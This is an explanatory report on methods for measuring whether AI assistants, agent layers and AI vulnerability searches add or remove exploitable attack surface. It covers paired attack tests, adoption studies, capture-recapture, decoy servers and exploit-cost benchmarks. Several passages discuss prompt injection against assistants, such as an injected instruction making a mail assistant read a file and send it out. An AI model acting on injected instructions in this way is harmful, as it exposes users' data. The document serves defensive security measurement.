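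## What measurements would show whether AI deployment adds or removes surface?

Catalogues of exploited flaws cover software as it is, not how many attacks the same organisations would have suffered without AI. To measure AI's effect, researchers have to compare two versions of the same situation:

net effect = exploitable routes with AI − exploitable routes without AI

Each route is one way an attacker can get through a deployment's exploitable surface. The versions with and without AI have to do the same job, so the version without AI includes any old code or manual work that the AI replaces.

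Suppose the old mail program has 12 such routes. Three go through an old plug-in interface, and one is tricking an employee into sending the wrong file. The vendor replaces the plug-in interface with the assistant, which adds five routes. The new total is 12 − 3 + 5 = 14, a net increase of two.

If the vendor also runs an AI search and closes four of the old routes, the total falls to 10. AI as a whole has then reduced the number from 12, but the search alone would have reduced it to 8, so the assistant still adds two. A vendor deciding whether to ship an assistant should therefore compare versions with and without it, assuming the same AI search in both. Someone asking whether AI as a whole has made the program safer should compare the version with the assistant and the search to one with neither.

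A plain count also gives every route the same weight. A better measure would weight each route by the harm it allows and the number of machines it affects, as the Manadhata–Wing metric partly does.

### Why CVE totals cannot give the answer

The same number of new CVEs can go with fewer flaws, more flaws or no change, as in these three invented years for the mail program:

| What happened | New CVEs | Change in flaws present |
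|---|---|---|
| An AI search found 40 old flaws and the vendor repaired them | 40 | −40 |
| A coding model added 40 flaws, and the vendor found and repaired them all after release | 40 | 0 |
| A coding model added 100 flaws, and the vendor found and repaired 40 of them after release | 40 | +60 |

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses CVE data to study Project Glasswing and acknowledges that the number of disclosures depends partly on how many flaws people confirm and decide to publish.

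### Testing one application with its agent layer on and off

The most direct test is to give the same attacker, which could be a team of people or an AI agent, the same budget to attack two copies of one application, one with the agent layer and one without. The attacker's skill, the data and most of the code are then the same, so they cannot explain a difference in the results.

Comparing the two totals isn't enough, because an attacker with a fixed budget has more to examine in the larger version and may miss old flaws there. Testers should also try every successful attack on the other copy. Suppose the attacker finds six routes with the agent on and five with it off:

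| Where the attack works | Found with the agent on | Found with the agent off | Different routes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the agent on | 4 | – | 4 |
| Only with the agent off | – | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4, including the same 2 | 4 |

Based on the raw totals, the agent appears to add one route. After cross-testing, the testers know of eight routes with the agent and five without it, a difference of three.

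*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check to link an attack to a particular flaw. The attack must succeed on the flawed version of a program and fail on a patched one. Switching off an agent layer is the equivalent of applying the patch.

The result still depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker with $100 might find only the easy prompt injections, while one with $10,000 might also find deep flaws in the old attachment code. Testers could report results at several budgets to show where they level off. In *PatchBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents repair flaws, raising the limit from $5 to $25 a task soon stopped helping, but attacks may need a much higher limit. Each test also needs several runs, because an AI attacker may find different flaws each time.

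A paired test covers only one application in one configuration. It also leaves out the manual process unless the testers try to trick employees as well, which many companies would be reluctant to allow.

The test can also be done mathematically, without an attacker. In *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification*, Lanzinger, Reiche and colleagues (2026) combine a model of a system's design with an analysis of its code to derive a tree of every attack that could succeed. The tree may also include attacks that would fail, so it gives an upper limit on the risk. They use it to show that CoRReCt, which runs a program on two machines and releases only matching results, lowers the risk of attacks that alter the output.

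The difference between two upper limits may not be close to the difference between the two true risks. The method also doesn't yet cover information leaks, which are a large part of the danger from a mail assistant. Someone would have to specify what the language model could output. The safest assumption is that it could output anything, but that might make the upper limit too high to be useful.

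### Comparing projects that adopt AI at different times

Difference-in-differences compares the change in projects that adopt AI with the change over the same period in projects that don't:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the average adopter goes from 20 reachable flaws to 32, while similar projects without AI go from 22 to 28. The estimated effect is (32 − 20) − (28 − 22) = 6 flaws. This subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups, such as the adopters' lower starting point, and changes that affect both groups equally, such as a better scanner. The estimate is valid only if, without AI, the adopters' count would have changed by the same amount as the other group's. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two counts changed by similar amounts before adoption.

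He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to the AI code editor Cursor. They compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted it with 1,380 similar ones that did not. After adoption, warnings from a code scanner rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%. The amount of code added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months.

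The warnings cover reliability and maintainability as well as security, and some are false alarms, so the 30% is only indirect evidence about vulnerabilities. The estimate also adjusts for project size, so it may leave out warnings that came from having more code. Those warnings count towards the net effect, because an attacker can use a flaw whether it came from worse code or more code.

The adoption dates are also uncertain. He and colleagues took them from Cursor instruction files that developers had saved in their projects. A developer can use Cursor without such a file, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. Projects with instruction files may also be unusually careful. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links such files to a smaller loss of quality after projects adopt coding agents, so the effect on less organised projects could be larger.

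*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) later found a similar pattern for coding agents that work more independently. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by 39%. Development sped up substantially only in projects that had not used AI tools before, but warnings rose in projects whether or not they had.

### A test on security outcomes

Mosk's study applies difference-in-differences to published vulnerabilities and attacks. It compares 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. The estimate comes from this equation, in which N is a company's number of vulnerabilities in a month:

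log(1 + N) = company effect + month effect + β × access + error

The first two terms control for fixed differences between companies and changes common to every company in a given month. The estimate of β was 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by roughly 120%, or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per company per month. A test using a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect, which makes it less likely that disclosure trends in the two groups were already diverging.

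The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Against 26 large companies outside China, the coefficient was 0.339, or about 40%. That comparison had to end in May, before Anthropic widened access and before most of the rise, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

The programme also affected companies outside it. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. A small number also seem to have moved some effort to Chinese products. This shift in effort raises disclosures in the comparison groups, which makes the estimated effect too small.

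The extra disclosures did not lead to a detectable rise in attacks. The share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4% by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. The share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

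This is the best evidence so far on how AI searches affect security outcomes, but little of it applies to agents inside products. A study of those agents would need the date each product added one, and the same scanner run on every monthly version before and after that date. It would also have to account for companies that add an agent as part of a larger release, since other new features could cause part of the change.

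### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same idea, called capture–recapture, since the early 1990s. If two independent searches find 60 and 50 flaws, with 20 in common, the estimated total is:

60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The second search found 20 of the first search's 60 flaws, or a third, so the 50 flaws it found are probably a third of the total, which would be 150. The two searches found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different flaws, which would leave 60 unfound. A common correction for small samples, (61 × 51 ÷ 21) − 1, gives a total of 147.

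Researchers could estimate AI's net effect by estimating the total number of flaws, found and unfound, in the versions with and without AI, then subtracting the second total from the first. Including unfound flaws would reduce the distortion that arises when one version is searched more thoroughly than the other.

The formula underestimates the total if both searches tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the program has 150 flaws, but two similar models can detect only 75 of them. If the models find 60 and 50 of those 75 independently, they will have about 60 × 50 ÷ 75 = 40 in common. The estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. The searches have found 70 different flaws, so only five seem to remain when there are actually 80.

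In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 at a medium setting found the same 25 flaws from Snyk's reference list in all five of its scans. For any two of those scans, the formula estimates a total of 25 flaws (25 × 25 ÷ 25), but the list has 44. In the largest test program, the same model at a high setting missed every path traversal flaw on the list in all five scans. More scans by that model would probably have made the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

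False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, because two searches rarely report the same nonexistent flaw. If the second search in the first example also reports ten flaws that don't exist, the formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 20 = 180. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) derives how large this error is when the first list is complete and correct. If only 80% of the second list is real, the estimate is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the true total. Testers should therefore confirm each finding before counting it.

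The estimate is better when the searchers work in different ways, as a language model, a conventional scanner and a human team do. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which one team finds flaws, leaves them in place and checks whether a second team finds them too. This is safe before release but leaves users exposed if the program is already on sale. The estimate is also less useful if developers are changing the code quickly.

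The same work describes planting flaws for testers to find. If they find 30 of 40 planted flaws, they have probably found about three-quarters of the real ones, provided the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. This is difficult to ensure for an agent, because the most damaging attack path may depend on an unusual combination of tools.

### Decoys that record what attackers use

Decoy servers can supplement tests and estimates of what attackers could do by recording what they try. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up decoy Ollama servers in cloud and university networks. Over 84 days, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most of these interactions were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, but some visitors also tried path traversal, cryptocurrency mining and prompt injection.

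The decoy had no model behind it, so it could record a prompt injection but not whether the attack would have worked. It also had no ordinary version for comparison. A better design for measuring the net effect would put pairs of decoys online at randomly assigned addresses. The decoys in each pair would be identical except that one has an agent layer.

Suppose attackers break into 14 of the decoys that have an agent and 9 of the paired decoys that don't, and that 8 of the 14 attacks went through the agent layer. The agent added about five break-ins, since three of those eight attackers would probably have got in another way. Counting attacks by component would attribute all eight to the agent and overstate its effect. Comparing the paired decoys corrects for this.

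Decoys mostly attract people who scan the whole internet. They are much less likely to attract someone who writes a convincing email to one company's assistant, and a decoy mailbox has no real colleagues or contracts for such an email to mention. Experienced attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave. A low count of attacks on decoys would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is safe from targeted attacks.

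### What a working exploit costs

The cost of building a working attack combines many differences between two versions of a program in one number. If the cheapest attack on the mail program costs $2,000 without the assistant and $300 with it, the assistant has made the program easier to attack, even if its total number of flaws has fallen. Testers have to measure both versions at the same time and with the same model, because attacks get cheaper as models improve.

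BountyBench was an early attempt to measure the cost of finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw with AI. It used 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid finders between $10 and $30,485. With OpenAI's o3 model, the coding agent Codex found a flaw in 12.5% of tasks, exploited a flaw described to it in 47.5%, and repaired one in 90%. When costs are divided by these success rates, finding a flaw cost about 14 times as much as exploiting a known one, and repairing one cost somewhat less than exploiting one. These results date from May 2025, so BountyBench is now useful mainly for its method.

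Newer tests use harder attacks. In *ExploitGym* (2026), by Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, agents start with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on 120. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) later reported costs on 869 of these cases. The last column below shows the total cost, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

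| System | Average cost per case | Successful exploits | Cost per successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $35.43 | 129 | $239 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.3 | $20.91 | 157 | $116 |

Because GLM-5.3 is downloadable, attackers could use a similar system without a company's permission. The $116 doesn't include the cost of finding the flaw. It is also an average for the flaws that the system exploited, and the other 712 may cost far more to exploit or may be impossible for the system to exploit.

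Triggering a flaw is still much easier than exploiting it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents compiled programs and their patches, with a nominal budget of 1,000 model calls per task. The agents' success rate was 64 to 79 percentage points higher for recovering the original flaw than for exploiting it. Counting every crash as an exploitable route would therefore greatly overstate the attack surface.

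PatchBench found that rerunning only the original attack makes patches look better than they are, because a patch can block that attack without fixing the cause or can break something else. On average, agents passed only 63.4% of its stricter checks. Before crediting AI with removing an attack route, testers should try new attacks on the patched version.

### Indicators a vendor can track

The number of reachable flaws per deployment is more useful than the number per product, because customers use different settings. If 9,000 customers switch off file search, a flaw in that tool affects only those who left it on. The vendor can calculate the number per deployment by recording which features each installation uses, though that raises privacy concerns. The count leaves out prompt injections that don't depend on a flaw in the code.

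Comparing the permissions an agent has with those it uses partly fills this gap. If the mail assistant has ten permissions and uses six in a typical month, removing the other four would limit what an injected instruction could do, with little effect on most users. But a permission used once a year may still be necessary, and the six in regular use could include the two an attacker needs to read a file and send it out.

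The time it takes to get a fix installed shows how long a known flaw stays useful to an attacker. Suppose the vendor takes 10 days to release a fix, and users then install it at a steady rate over 60 days. The average machine is exposed for 10 + 30 = 40 days. Halving the vendor's time reduces this to 35 days, while halving the installation period reduces it to 25. In this example, AI that writes patches faster would help much less than automatic updates.

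Mosk had data for part of this chain. The median time for Linux distributions to ship a fix for a Glasswing company's flaw stayed at one day after the programme began, so the extra disclosures did not seem to slow them down. Mosk could not observe when users installed the fixes. The data also leave out flaws the companies had found but not yet disclosed, where a backlog would be most likely.

### Predicted exploitation scores

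The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every CVE a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe an attack using it in the next 30 days. The estimate comes from a statistical model trained on data from security companies that monitor their customers' networks. The model doesn't take past attacks on a flaw as an input, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers already use.

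Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, propose a score called LEV for the probability that someone has already observed an attack. It combines the EPSS scores p₁, p₂ and so on from successive 30-day periods:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a flaw has an EPSS score of 5% in each of six periods, its LEV is at least 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. One flaw in a WordPress plug-in never had an EPSS score above 16%, but its LEV reached 70% after about 19 months.

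The sum of the LEV scores for a group of flaws estimates how many of them attackers have used. Mell and Spring got 1,006, or 1.5%, for 66,125 CVEs published from March 2023 onwards. A vendor could compare the sum for the assistant's packages with the sum for the packages it replaced. But the scores cover attacks anywhere, so they don't show whether a flaw is reachable in the vendor's product.

LEV is also poor at identifying individual flaws. Even a list of every flaw it scored above 10% included no more than 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Mell and Spring say the margin of error is unknown because they lacked the data to test it.

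Mosk found that the number of disclosed flaws in the Glasswing companies' software more than doubled after the launch, while their average EPSS score hardly changed. The predicted number of attacks therefore rose, but the observed number did not. EPSS partly measures how dangerous a flaw looks from its description, so it may overstate the danger from flaws that AI found before attackers did. Neither system scores a prompt injection that has no CVE.

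### The records that are missing

All these designs would be easier to carry out if public records showed where AI was used. Most commits don't record whether a model wrote the code, and the Vibe Security Radar can detect only tools that leave a trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used several methods to search 180 million repositories for signs of coding agents. A census like this could supply adoption dates for many more comparisons.

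Comparisons of projects before and after they adopt an AI agent need care. In four projects that adopted the agent OpenHands, commits rose from 151 in the six months before adoption to 752 in the five months after. Four projects are too few to generalise from, and people may have adopted the agent because they were about to do more work anyway.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for signs of coding agents in the commits cited by GitHub's security advisories. It separates direct evidence, such as a named agent, from weaker signs, such as an instruction file in the project. The file shows that the project was ready for an agent, but not that an agent wrote the fix.

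Better records of who wrote the code would not settle every disagreement. *SWE-chat* (2026) scanned projects before and after each commit and found 0.47 new flaws per thousand lines when an agent wrote the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Both kinds of commit added more flaws than they fixed. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed 37,623 labelled pull requests from five agents, found fewer security problems in them than in matched human ones. The results may differ because pull requests usually go through review, while many of the commits in *SWE-chat* may not have.

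The size of each change matters too. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, which nobody had commented on, left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. This is compatible with the higher rate in SWE-chat, because at 0.47 flaws per thousand lines, a 50-line change would add a flaw only about 2% of the time.

Security advisories have no standard field for a model's role. A useful one would show whether the model wrote the flawed code, found the flaw or was a component that the attack passes through. Mosk reports that the official record names a finder for fewer than half of CVEs, and had to combine many other sources to reach 73%. The resulting list of 41,299 finders includes only 14 AI systems, probably because people who use a model are usually credited under their own names.

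Nobody has a full inventory of deployed agents either. *When MCP Servers Attack* cites a count of more than 16,000 public MCP servers as of August 2025, but one published server may run on no machines or on 100,000. An inventory would need to record the number of installations, their versions and permissions, and the untrusted sources they read. Companies could keep these records private and share only totals.

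They would also need logs of what the agents do. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture–recapture to estimate how many actions incomplete logs have missed. If a company keeps one log in the agent framework and another in its network equipment, it could use the overlap to estimate how many actions neither recorded. Two logs that both rely on the framework would tend to miss the same actions, so the estimate would again be too low.
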